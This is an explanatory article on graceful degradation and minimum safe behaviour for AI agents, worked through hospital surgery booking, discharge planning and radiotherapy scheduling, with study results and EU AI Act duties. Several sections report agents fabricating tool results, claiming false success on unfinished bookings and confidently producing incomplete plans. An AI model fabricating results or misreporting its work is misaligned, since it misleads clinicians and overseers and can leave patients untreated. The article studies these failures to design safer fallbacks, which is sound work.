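# Graceful degradation in AI agents: minimum safe behaviour when a model fails, with hospital scheduling as the main case

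## What graceful degradation means for an AI agent

A system degrades gracefully when a failure disables some of its functions but the functions that protect people keep working. Engineers have long designed cars, aircraft and computer networks to fail this way. The same idea applies to AI agents, in which a language model or another kind of AI chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or machinery. An agent built on a language model can change a record or cancel an appointment, while the model on its own produces text.

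Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book operations, and a patient needs a tumour removed. The agent reserves an operating room for Thursday at nine, but the model behind it stops responding before it can reserve the surgeon. The hospital's calendar now shows a room booked for the patient, with nobody to operate. A clerk glancing at the screen would see an ordinary booking. At that moment, the hospital needs a simpler way of working, with behaviour that someone specified and tested beforehand.

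### Faults, errors and failures

Computer engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Most engineers use the definitions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

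In the surgery example, the fault is whatever stopped the model, perhaps an outage at the company that runs it. The error is the calendar entry that gives a patient a room but no surgeon. The failure happens on Thursday, when the patient arrives and nobody can operate. Many errors never cause a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, because something overwrites the bad state or nothing ever uses it. A clerk who spots the stray room booking on Tuesday prevents the failure, even though the fault and the error have already occurred. Graceful degradation has to act in that same period, after the error and before the failure.

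The scheme also applies at more than one level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system. When a model stops answering, the model has failed, but the hospital's own service does not have to fail with it.

### Stopping, carrying on, and carrying on with less

A system that degrades gracefully keeps working after a fault, but at a reduced level. For example, a car with an engine fault limits its own speed, and the driver gets home slowly. A fail-safe system stops harmlessly, as a lift does when its brakes grip during a power cut. A fail-operational system keeps working as before, as when a backup generator supplies a building with the same voltage after the grid fails.

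Usage is looser than these one-line examples suggest. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving widely use such terms without defining them, and that automotive safety standards largely do the same. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, a definition that does not require the system to stop.

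If its model fails, the surgery agent could halt and alert a clerk. It could also use failover, which means switching to an equivalent spare, such as a second model, with no intended loss of function. Or it could use a fallback, which means switching to a degraded mode. ("Fallback" can also mean the simpler method itself.) A degraded mode is a defined way of running with fewer powers or less ability than normal. For example, the booking software might still show the calendar and record requests but leave every new booking to a person. A system can have several degraded modes, ranging from slow or limited service to emergency service.

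Some software built on language models already works like this. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a small model writes the hints. If the model fails, the game shows generic template hints, and it stays fully playable even if the model never produces a usable reply. *SIGMA* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated traffic controller that drops to a simpler configuration when it loses its language model. The experimenters made the model fail at random, with probability *p* in each simulated episode, so the expected performance is

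(1 − *p*) × *J*(full) + *p* × *J*(fallback),

where each *J* is the performance measured in that configuration. As *p* rises, performance slides towards the fallback's level, and the controller keeps running throughout.

That formula tells a hospital manager in advance how much harm to expect from a bad month, but only if the controller switches every time the model fails. If the system detects only a share *d* of the failures, the second term shrinks to *p* × *d* × *J*(fallback), and we must add a third term, *p* × (1 − *d*) × *J*(unnoticed). The third term covers behaviour that nobody designed or tested, and with agents it may well be the largest source of harm.

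### Why agents are harder than ordinary software

A conventional booking program mostly fails in ways its programmers can recognise, such as an error code or a blank screen. It usually does the same thing when given the same input, so a test it passed in March is still evidence of how it will behave in April.

Agents are much less repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two test suites simulates a customer-service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it, and scored each task's consistency as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04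 if three succeed. Consistency was low across all the models, so one correct booking is weak evidence that an agent will schedule a hospital's operations reliably. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little.

A booking agent that stops partway through a task can also leave a booking half finished, whereas a chatbot leaves only an incomplete sentence. The model that failed is often the one that has to work out what went wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in only 19% to 68% of cases after their calls to files, databases and other tools failed.

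### Four ways an agent fails

The model may give no answer, as in the surgery example. It may produce an explicit error or pass one on from a tool, such as "access denied" or "service unavailable". It may give a fluent wrong answer, such as a message confirming a surgeon who has not been told about Thursday. Or it may repeat itself endlessly, querying the calendar for a free surgeon with slightly different wording each time.

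Silence and explicit errors are easy to detect because ordinary program code can start a timer when it sends a request and can recognise an error code. Agents also cope fairly well with labelled faults. When Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, most models kept nearly all their accuracy. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that an agent reports a tool's failure honestly if the failure is explicit in the tool's reply.

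A fluent wrong answer carries no such label. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found agents asserting a value they did not have, or inventing a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases depending on the prompt, and the rate depended almost entirely on whether the reply signalled the failure. In the experiments of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, typically because the agent accepted bad data on first contact. This is silent failure: a failure that produces no error message, so that nobody knows to act. (Avižienis and colleagues use the same phrase for a system that delivers no output at all. The older literature therefore applies it to something a timer can catch.)

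One kind of failure, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, bears directly on half-finished bookings. The agent reports a task as complete when the system's records show otherwise. On a suite of simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Asking a second model to check the work did not reliably help, because the checking models took the confident closing message as evidence. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a situation closer to the missing surgeon, by removing a tool the agent needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. In many hospitals the room calendar and the surgeon's diary are separate systems, so a booking agent could easily face this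 situation.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a study of 900 runs by agents built on large language models (LLMs), found models replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative. In a surgery calendar, an agent that can't find the requested surgeon might choose another with a similar name.

Evidence from live use is thinner. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, most of which kept passing during most of the incidents. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. In the cases the paper describes as most dangerous, the model had turned an error into smooth, believable prose. The 70% figure comes from a single system and may not hold for others, but a hospital should not assume that its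 bookings are right because the automated checks pass.

Endless repetition can also go unnoticed, in this case because the agent looks busy. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, notes that looping has no built-in failure signal and tends to surface indirectly, as a timeout or an unexplained deadlock. Agents fall into loops partly because they treat faults as temporary and retry with small variations, as *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) observed. A timer that detects inactivity won't catch a looping agent, so the designer needs to cap the number of steps or check that the booking has moved forward.

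### How hospitals schedule

Hospital scheduling involves several jobs that use the same people and rooms. The largest by volume is scheduling outpatient appointments, where a patient comes in for a consultation or a test and goes home the same day. England had 119.4 million outpatient appointments in 2018, and patients attended 93.5 million of them, according to the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch's report *Outpatient appointments intended but not booked after inpatient stays* (2021).

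Operating rooms are scarcer and harder to fill. An operation needs a room, a surgeon, an anaesthetist, nurses and equipment at the same hour, and often a bed afterwards. Hospitals commonly give each surgeon or specialty fixed blocks of room time and fill them from a waiting list. An emergency can push the whole day back. Treatment courses, such as chemotherapy or radiotherapy, require a series of sessions at medically set intervals, so moving one session may force others to move. All of this depends on nurse rosters, which usually set shifts weeks ahead, because a clinic or an operating room cannot open without enough qualified nurses.

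Different people have authority over these decisions. A clinician decides whether a patient needs an operation and how urgently. A booking clerk or scheduler finds the date. On the day of surgery, a senior nurse or a manager may reorder the list. A nurse manager normally approves the roster. An agent that books surgery mainly takes over the clerk's work, but if it changes the urgency assigned to a case, it is making the clinician's decision.

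A hard constraint is a rule that no accepted schedule may break, such as six hours between two radiotherapy doses on one day, or one surgeon in one room at a time. A soft constraint is a preference that the scheduler may override for a penalty, such as a patient's preferred hour. The difference matters when the model is unreliable, because ordinary program code can check hard constraints without the model. This code, called a validator, tests the model's output against the hard constraints before the output takes effect. A validator that requires every operating room to have a surgeon would prevent Thursday at nine from being shown as a confirmed operation, however confidently the agent's message was worded.

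### Why doing nothing is not automatically safe

An empty calendar breaks none of the rules just mentioned, because no surgeon is in two rooms and no radiotherapy doses fall too close together. A validator with only those rules would pass a schedule in which nobody receives any treatment, and an agent that halts at the first sign of trouble would look safe. The validator also needs a rule that each patient must have a date that falls before waiting becomes dangerous.

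This complicates the idea of a safe state, a condition in which a system can be left for a stated time without causing further harm. A driverless car can sometimes reach a safe state by stopping, but a booking agent that stops is safe only until the first patient on its list becomes overdue. That may take weeks for a routine check-up. For suspected cancer, the English standard described in HSIB's report allowed two weeks from referral to the first specialist appointment, so ten idle days would use up most of the time allowed.

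Hospital bookings can fail without any AI being involved. HSIB cites a small audit, published by Wimble in 2012, of a unit that had no ward clerk for about six weeks. During that time, nobody booked a follow-up appointment for any patient the unit discharged. Even a complete stop like this can go unnoticed if nobody is expecting a booking. HSIB found that hospitals had to track patients on the urgent cancer and 18-week pathways, but other patients had much weaker protection. Some hospital trusts did not learn of a missing appointment unless the patient told them.

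Missed follow-up harms patients, though the harm is hard to count. HSIB also cites a 2017 review by Davis and colleagues of 145,234 episodes in which eye patients dropped out of follow-up. Administrative processes accounted for 54.8% of them. Among the patients who were seriously harmed and whose cases the hospital investigated in detail, 75% had no appointment even though a clinician had clearly planned one. Harm is harder to attribute in a single case. Pauline, the patient at the centre of HSIB's report, left hospital twice in 2018 with a planned follow-up that nobody booked, and died in February 2019 of complex health problems. HSIB did not examine her clinical care, so its report does not establish that the missing appointments contributed to her death.

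Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights 'language gap' across the NHS* recounts another HSIB case, in which a three-year-old needed an MRI scan to rule out cancer. The hospital cancelled the first appointment because the child had not fasted. The instructions had been sent in English, which the family could not understand. The second appointment came eleven weeks later because the booking team had received no confirmation that it needed to make one. The scan found cancer, and the child later died. The case shows how long an urgent request can go unhandled when each part of a hospital assumes that another part is dealing with it, though it does not prove that the delay determined the outcome. HSIB's successor body, HSSIB, reports in *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* (2025) that information about necessary follow-up care still often reaches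 community services late, incomplete or not at all.

### Three questions for any fallback

When the model fails, the system must still maintain its minimum safe behaviour, the short list of things it must do and must never do in every mode, including the worst. A surgery-booking agent's list might forbid it to show an operation as confirmed when there is a room but no surgeon, and require it to keep the patient on the waiting list until she has both.

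Different failures need different checks. A timer detects when the model has stopped responding, and a step limit detects a loop. A validator detects a broken hard constraint, but not a well-formed booking for the wrong patient. Noticing that error may require a person to read the output.

Recovery is the return to normal service, including the repair of half-finished work and of records made during the disruption. It often begins with a handover, the transfer of a task and its current state from the system to a person. In the surgery example, somebody has to find the room that was booked without a surgeon, and complete or release the booking, before the agent restarts and reserves a second room for the same patient.

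## A hospital discharge agent: writing down its authority and when it must stop

Discharging a patient from hospital involves several interdependent tasks. Staff compare the drugs the patient took before admission with those prescribed on the ward, which is called medication reconciliation. They also book follow-up appointments, get the insurer's approval if required, and write instructions for the patient to follow at home. A doctor then signs the discharge. An agent that fails partway through could leave the patient with an out-of-date drug list, or without a follow-up appointment because everyone assumed someone else had booked it.

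Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, use a hypothetical discharge agent to show how a team could write down what an agent may do and when it must give control back. In their design, a coordinating program called the orchestrator divides the work among three specialist agents. One handles medications, another insurance and scheduling, and the third drafts the patient's instructions. Arora and colleagues shaped the scheme with two senior practitioners, one of them from healthcare, but have not tested it in use.

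### Whether to use an agent at all

Before building anything, the team has to show that a simpler tool would not do. Arora and colleagues propose six tests:

1. Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance. Discharges are full of exceptions.
2. The task depends on unstructured information, such as clinical notes and insurers' letters.
3. The task requires action in several systems, here the health record and the insurers' systems.
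4. People can check progress along the way, for example by seeing whether a clinician has signed.
5. The team can limit the harm. No discharge becomes final without a clinician's approval.
6. The agent must beat the existing method by a margin the team sets beforehand. For the discharge agent, that means cutting delays and medication reconciliation errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

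A good candidate passes most of the six tests, and the discharge agent passes all of them by its designers' own assessment. The designers also assess a code-review agent, which fails four, and recommend a plain language-model pipeline instead.

The sixth test makes it harder to justify the agent after the fact, but 90 episodes is a small sample. If 30% of discharges had a medication error before the agent arrived, we would expect 27 discharges with an error in 90 episodes, and a 20% cut would mean 21 or fewer. An agent that changed nothing would reach that target by chance about one time in ten.

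An agent is unsuitable, however well it scores on other criteria, if a fixed workflow already performs adequately or if the actions are "irreversible or high-stakes". Discharge is high-stakes, so the agent qualifies only because a clinician keeps the final step. A hospital that only needs to book a check-up six weeks after each routine operation probably doesn't need an agent, since an ordinary program can do that. Even where an agent is the better choice, the simpler method it replaces is an obvious candidate for the fallback, and the team should keep it working.

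### What the agent may do

Arora and colleagues then write a delegation policy that sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may read the patient's chart, compare medication lists and retrieve scheduling information on its own. It may flag a discrepancy between medication lists and draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order, even if told to.

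These tiers already limit the damage from a fluent wrong answer. If the medication agent invents a dose, the dose goes into a draft, where a clinician can catch the error before the patient sees it. The chance of catching it depends on how carefully the clinician reads, which the policy can't guarantee.

None of the tiers covers booking an appointment. The agent may retrieve scheduling information, and one of its three specialists connects to outpatient booking systems, but the example leaves unclear whether that specialist may reserve a slot alone. For a scheduling agent, this is the most important permission to specify. A hospital could let the agent hold a slot provisionally and require a clerk to confirm it, so that an unfinished booking would be visibly provisional.

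The policy also covers memory, coordination, monitoring and later changes. If the specialist agents produce conflicting results, the orchestrator must take the conflict to a clinician. After upgrading the model, the hospital must retest the tier boundaries and escalation rules, since the upgrade could change how the agent behaves at those points. Public commitments of this kind are rare. Arora and colleagues cite a survey of 30 deployed agents that found no disclosed internal safety evaluation for 25 of them.

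### When it must stop, and what it leaves behind

The discharge agent must stop when chart data has been missing for two hours, when the system is unavailable, or when a clinician overrides it. It must also escalate an unresolved conflict after *N* attempts, a number the hospital would have to choose. If the agent exceeds a time limit, the orchestrator hands the context to the on-call clinician. Arora and colleagues point out that "keep trying" is itself a decision about requirements, and that teams who leave it out often get runaway behaviour.

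But a stopping condition determines only when the agent stops, not what state the discharge is left in or who is responsible for it next. Suppose a patient has just started a blood thinner and is due to leave on Friday at six. At two o'clock the agent finds that the pharmacy record is missing, and at four it stops, as the policy requires. By then it has held a Monday clinic slot for a blood test and drafted instructions that list the old drugs. The ward's screen still shows the patient leaving at six. A nurse who finds the draft could easily mistake it for the final version.

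The second condition has a more basic problem, because the orchestrator can't transfer anything to the on-call clinician if it is down itself. Some other program has to detect that it has stopped responding and raise the alarm, and the state of the discharge has to be stored where staff can read it without the agent. The memory rule could make this worse, because the agent deletes its working notes when the episode closes, and the policy leaves open whether a stop counts as closing it. If it does, the clinician who takes over may find the notes gone.

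A complete entry would add the resulting state, the person responsible for the work, and what happens if that person doesn't respond. The entries below are examples, and a hospital would choose its own times and roles.

| Why the agent stops | State of the discharge | Who holds it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart data missing for two hours | On hold. The draft carries the label "incomplete" and nobody can print it. The clinic slot stays reserved until noon the next day. | The ward doctor responsible for the patient, who receives a list of the missing items | After 30 minutes, the on-call doctor gets a page |
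| System unavailable | On hold. Only steps that appear in the hospital's own records count as done. | The nurse in charge of the ward, whom a separate timer alerts | The nurse in charge of the next shift checks every open discharge by hand |
| Clinician override | Frozen. The agent lists each step it has taken and reverses none of them by itself. | The clinician who overrode it | The case stays on the ward's list of open discharges until someone accepts it |

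A discharge can't stay on hold for long, because the patient occupies a bed that somebody else may need and the clinic slot expires at noon. Every hold therefore needs an expiry time, after which a person must decide again. Hospitals already write procedures for working without computers, as the Irish case later shows, and the second row could point to those.

### Rules that may bend and rules that may not

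An agent working with less information than usual may have to give something up, and somebody should decide beforehand what that can be. Software engineers worked on this problem well before language models. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) presents a language for writing the requirements of systems that adapt while they run. Engineers usually write a requirement as something the system SHALL do. In RELAX, they check whether each requirement must always hold. If so, it is an invariant and stays unchanged. If it need not always hold, and conditions might make it impossible to satisfy in full, they rewrite it with a phrase such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE.

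Their main example is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. The fridge should recognise every food package, but if a sensor fails, recognising as many as possible is acceptable. *RELAX*, the longer account by Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues (2010), makes the alarm that sounds when Mary shows no activity during waking hours an invariant, a requirement that must always be met.

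For the discharge agent, an invariant might read:

> The system SHALL show a follow-up appointment as confirmed only while the clinic's calendar holds both a slot and a named clinician for it.

A rule that may bend might read:

> The follow-up appointment SHALL take place AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 7 days after discharge. It SHALL take place BEFORE day 14.
>
> ENV: the number of days between discharge and appointment.
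> MON: the discharge record; the clinic's calendar.
> REL: the dates in the two records give the number of days.
> DEP: a later appointment delays the review of the patient's medication.

ENV is the relevant fact about the world, and MON is what the system can observe. REL connects the two, and DEP records which other requirements are harmed when this one is relaxed. Separating ENV from MON is useful here because agents often report success that the records contradict. The clinic's calendar belongs under MON, but an agent's own message that it has booked the appointment does not.

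RELAX gives "as close as possible" a mathematical meaning through fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A hospital could score an appointment *d* days after discharge as

*m*(*d*) = 1 − |*d* − 7| / 7, for *d* from 0 to 14.

An appointment on day 7 scores 1, and an appointment on day 10 scores about 0.57. The score measures how well the date fits the rule, not the probability that the appointment will happen.

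*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) objects that such requirements are vague, because a designer can only claim to have satisfied them to some degree. It singles out AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, which technically permits any delay. The objection is serious for hospitals, where a request that remains "as early as possible" for months looks much like a forgotten one. Whittle and colleagues' own example changed from ensuring that Mary drank enough EVENTUALLY, in the 2009 version, to ensuring that she did so BEFORE bedtime, in the 2010 version. A soft target with a hard deadline is much safer than a soft target alone, which is why the rule above has a deadline on day 14.

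RELAX also fits graceful degradation less well because it was designed to let a system adapt in ways nobody had foreseen, without listing every alternative behaviour in advance. A hospital would generally want that list, because it can't test a fallback that the agent improvises during a failure. RELAX is better suited to deciding which rules a degraded mode may loosen than to designing the mode itself. Arora and colleagues note that it also has no way to express approvals or handovers, and in 2010 Whittle and colleagues reported that no industrial partner had yet applied it independently.

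### Checking a discharge plan with ordinary code

Written rules protect patients only if something checks that they are followed. In January 2026, researchers reported an experiment that gave this job to a fixed program. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the planner and drafted discharge plans for 50 hospital patients from their past records. The fixed program, called the auditor, contained no language model. It checked that each plan included a follow-up appointment, medication reconciliation, patient education and symptom monitoring.

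With one attempt per patient, only 32% of the plans contained all four. Follow-up appointments appeared in 96%, while education and monitoring each appeared in 54%. When the system could redraft a plan after an internal check, the share of complete plans rose to 86%, and the average time per patient rose from 17.4 to 19.7 seconds. The researchers also stored incomplete plans that the model had rated highly and reran them later. All seven reruns produced complete plans, though seven is too few to show much.

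The model's confidence is more worrying. On the first attempt, the auditor failed 33 of the 50 plans, and the model had given all 33 a confidence of at least 0.8. Redrafting cut the failures to seven, again all with high confidence. The researchers report that the model's confidence matched its results much better after redrafting. The match did improve, but because the plans got better. Average confidence barely moved, from 0.88 to 0.86, and the model was no better at identifying its bad plans.

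Arora and colleagues suggest uncertainty thresholds as one kind of stopping condition, but a rule that stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 would not have caught any of the incomplete plans in this experiment. The researchers' own proposal for hospital use would send a failed plan to a person if the model had low confidence in it, and back to the model if it had high confidence. On these results, every failed plan would have gone back to the model and none to a person.

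The auditor also checked very little. A plan that booked the wrong clinic would have passed because it contained a follow-up appointment. The auditor recorded its verdicts but blocked nothing, so a hospital would still need a gate to keep failed plans from reaching patients. The experiment supports only the claim that ordinary code can find missing items that a language model confidently overlooks, and that a second attempt often supplies them.

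### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and two articles deal with failure. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to override or reverse its output. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

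Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it requires technical and organisational measures to that end. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

Neither article defines a safe state, so a provider could plausibly argue that a frozen discharge agent has halted safely, even with the patient still waiting on the ward. The articles also omit the information that the delegation policy's missing columns would contain, and the hospital would have to supply it.

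Whether these duties apply depends on what the agent does. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and appointment booking as such is not among them. Three entries come close:

- Emergency patient triage is on the list, so an agent that orders patients in an emergency department could count. One that ranks a waiting list for planned surgery is a less clear case.
- Deciding on behalf of a public authority who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, is also on the list. An agent that removes patients from a public waiting list might fall under this entry, whereas one that merely finds them a date probably would not.
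- Among employment uses, the list includes allocating tasks on the basis of workers' behaviour or personal traits. A rostering agent that gives nurses shifts according to their past reliability could qualify.

A system on the list can still fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give practical examples of how to classify systems.

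An AI system can also be classed as high-risk through product law, if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that must be assessed by an outside body. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reads the draft guidelines as placing emergency triage tools that are medical devices under both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The discharge agent might qualify this way because it compares a patient's medications and flags problems for a clinician, which is closer to a medical function than finding a free slot.

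None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them from their original start date of 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include those covered by Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. A hospital that starts using a discharge agent before the relevant date will have to settle its stopping rules and handovers itself, because these two articles will not yet require it to.

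## Radiotherapy and clinic booking: language models checked by fixed rules

In the discharge experiment, the fixed program recorded which plans were incomplete but let them all through. A validator can also reject schedules, which is how Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) used one at Johns Hopkins University in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*. They asked ChatGPT 5.4 to schedule a year of radiotherapy for simulated patients, and accepted a schedule only if a Python program found no broken rules.

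Radiotherapy is hard to schedule because patients come back so often. A course takes between one and 52 sessions on a machine called a linear accelerator. Once it starts, it must continue every weekday until it ends, so a patient may need machine time for weeks.

### A simulated year on three machines

The simulation followed the working rules of the Johns Hopkins department, which has three machines. It covered 260 working days and 1,400 new patients, with about 90 patients treated on an average day. The workload was deliberately heavier than usual. Treatments filled 1,655 of the 1,800 minutes available each day.

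For each day, they gave ChatGPT a fixed set of instructions, the current calendar and the details of the new patients. The model couldn't run code or call a solver, and it had to return the complete schedule in one reply, which took about five minutes. The main hard constraints were these:

- A machine treats one patient at a time. The normal day runs from 7:00 to 17:00, with overtime only if necessary.
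- Some treatments need a particular machine.
- A new course can start only at three set times a day on each machine, and never on a Friday. One type of breast treatment can start only on a Monday.
- The first session of a course of several sessions takes 15 minutes longer than the rest.
- Patients who have two sessions a day need at least six hours between them.
- Patients who need an anaesthetic have morning appointments.

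The validator checked that each schedule followed these rules and included every patient. The researchers also reviewed a random sample of schedules and patients by hand. Treating a patient at roughly the same hour all week was only a soft constraint.

### Patients left out although there was room

The most useful failures occurred while Zhang and colleagues were developing their instructions on a separate set of about 40 simulated days. The model sometimes left eligible patients unscheduled although the machines had room for them. The researchers attribute this to the model treating the task as producing a feasible schedule rather than booking every patient. Even an empty calendar obeys every timing rule, so checking those rules doesn't reveal missing patients. A clerk would notice an empty calendar, but might not notice that 2 of 90 patients were missing.

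The model also left idle gaps between patients, scheduled some second daily sessions after closing time, and gave one machine a list that ended hours before the others. If the instructions mentioned a rule only once, the model applied it inconsistently.

The researchers fixed all these problems by rewording the instructions. They told the model to schedule every patient whenever possible and to check that nobody was left unassigned, and they repeated the critical rules in several places. With the final instructions, every schedule in the reported evaluation satisfied the hard constraints.

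That is a good result, but a rule that works better when repeated is closer to a strong hint than to a constraint. The validator's check, rather than the rule, would stop an incomplete schedule from reaching patients. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many replies the check rejected, so we can't tell how often it was needed.

### The completeness rule

A workable completeness rule is that every patient either has a booking or appears on a list that a named person holds. Requiring a booking for everyone would be too strict. For example, three machines with three starting times each can begin nine courses of radiotherapy a day. If ten patients are due to start on Tuesday, a validator that requires a booking for each of them will reject every possible schedule, including the best one.

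The rule is easy to write in the notation that Zhang and colleagues used for a conventional solver. Let *x*(*a*, *m*, *t*) equal 1 if appointment *a* takes place on machine *m* at time *t*, and 0 otherwise. Their solver requires these values to add up to exactly 1 for each appointment, so it can't leave anybody out. A hospital could add a second quantity, *y*(*a*), which equals 1 if the appointment is on the named person's list:

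*y*(*a*) + Σ *x*(*a*, *m*, *t*) = 1 for every appointment *a*,

where the sum runs over all machines and times. A forgotten appointment gives 0 and a double booking gives 2, so both fail the check.

Suppose four patients need machine 1 on a Tuesday, and the model returns this schedule:

| Time | Patient | Timing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00–8:15 | A, in the middle of a course | Within opening hours |
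| 8:15–8:30 | B, first of two sessions that day | Within opening hours |
| 9:00–9:30 | C, starting a course | 9:00 is a permitted starting time |
| 14:30–14:45 | B, second session | More than six hours after the first |

No two appointments overlap and every row obeys its timing rule, but patient D, who was also due to start that day, is missing. The total for D's appointment is 0, so the validator rejects the schedule. The machine is free at 11:00 and 14:00, both permitted starting times, and the obvious repair is to book D into one of them. If D's treatment plan isn't ready, the repair is to add an entry to the list with D's name, the reason, the person responsible and a deadline for their decision.

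The check has to count sessions, not just patients. If the model had dropped B's second session, B would still appear in the schedule, and the six-hour rule would have no second session to compare with the first. The record of who is due must also come from the doctors' prescriptions, not from the model. Otherwise a patient missing from the model's input would also be missing from the check, and the validator wouldn't detect the omission.

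A hospital can follow this rule without a model, which makes it a good candidate for minimum safe behaviour. ChatGPT 5.2 and 5.3, which the researchers tried earlier in the project, occasionally stalled for long periods without producing a complete schedule. During a stall, the hospital can keep existing bookings and put every patient without one on the list. But this only protects patients if somebody works through the list. The simulated clinic took in about 27 new patients a week, and a scheduler given that many names on top of the usual work may not reach them all in time.

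### What the clinic would lose without the model

Zhang and colleagues compared the model with two conventional methods. One was a heuristic, a simple procedure that places appointments one at a time in the best free slot it can find. The other used CP-SAT, an optimisation program that searches, within a time limit, for the best schedule for a whole day. They also had each method reschedule the patients from six real weeks at the clinic, a total of 2,043 appointments.

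The table shows the model's results with its final set of preferences, and the conventional methods' results with settings that favoured regular hours and staying on one machine. "Regular hours" is the share of sessions that fell within a one-hour window over the week.

| Workload | Method | Regular hours | Changes of machine | Days with overtime | Idle minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated year | ChatGPT 5.4 | 98.6% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 47 |
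| Simulated year | Heuristic | 94.3% | 24.3% | 15.8% | 123 |
| Simulated year | CP-SAT | 90.0% | 4.6% | 29.2% | 94 |
| Six real weeks | ChatGPT 5.4 | 99.5% | 7.7% | 0% | 130 |
| Six real weeks | Heuristic | 97.8% | 27.2% | 0% | 219 |
| Six real weeks | CP-SAT | 97.5% | 9.3% | 0% | 379 |
| Six real weeks | The clinic's own staff | 86.7% | 5.6% | 20.0% | 466 |

The researchers wanted to know whether the model was competitive, and on these measures it was. For graceful degradation, it matters more that the conventional methods also obeyed every hard constraint, and did so quickly. If ChatGPT failed, the heuristic could take over with little effect on patients at the real clinic's workload. They would change machines more often, but nearly all would keep their regular hours, and no staff would work late.

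At the heavier simulated workload, the loss is larger but still modest. If the model failed on one day in ten and the heuristic scheduled those days, overtime would occur on about 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 15.8% = 2.7% of days. This estimate is rough because each method ran alone for the whole year, and nobody tested switching methods partway through patients' courses of treatment. It may also be too high, because the researchers did not tune the conventional methods thoroughly.

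The comparison with the clinic's own staff deserves more suspicion. The program may have cut idle time from 466 minutes to 130 by scheduling better than the staff, or by leaving out constraints that the staff follow. Zhang and colleagues accept that the real clinic probably had constraints missing from their rules. A validator can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down, so a hospital should find out why its staff leave gaps in the schedule before it closes them.

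### Impossible requests and missing emergencies

The researchers also tested ten kinds of impossible request, such as starting a course on a Friday or starting more patients in a day than there were start times. The model identified the conflict every time. It suggested the next valid day or flagged the request for human review, and never silently broke a rule to fit the request.

The reusable instructions covered how to handle infeasible requests, so the test mostly shows that the model could recognise problems described in its instructions. Asking for human review in a chat reply also doesn't put the patient on anyone's list, and ordinary code would have to do that.

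The study excluded cancellations, machine breakdowns, emergency additions and changes to treatment plans, so it doesn't test degradation. Its figures imply that losing one of the three machines would leave 1,200 minutes before overtime, against an average need of 1,655. The missing 455 minutes amount to about 25 patients, and treating them would take nearly four hours of overtime on each remaining machine. If machine 3 failed, overtime wouldn't be enough, because one new patient in five needs a treatment that only that machine gives.

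In that situation, no schedule satisfies all the rules, and somebody has to decide which patients can safely wait, as Irish cancer centres had to do during the cyberattack described later. Staff would also have to phone patients to agree on new times. Zhang and colleagues say their system can't replace that work.

### Do current models keep to scheduling rules?

Other evidence on GPT-5.4 is much less encouraging. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems written in ordinary English, 149 of them nurse rosters. A schedule counted as valid only if it broke no hard constraint. GPT-5.5 did best, with 55.9% valid schedules, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5.4.

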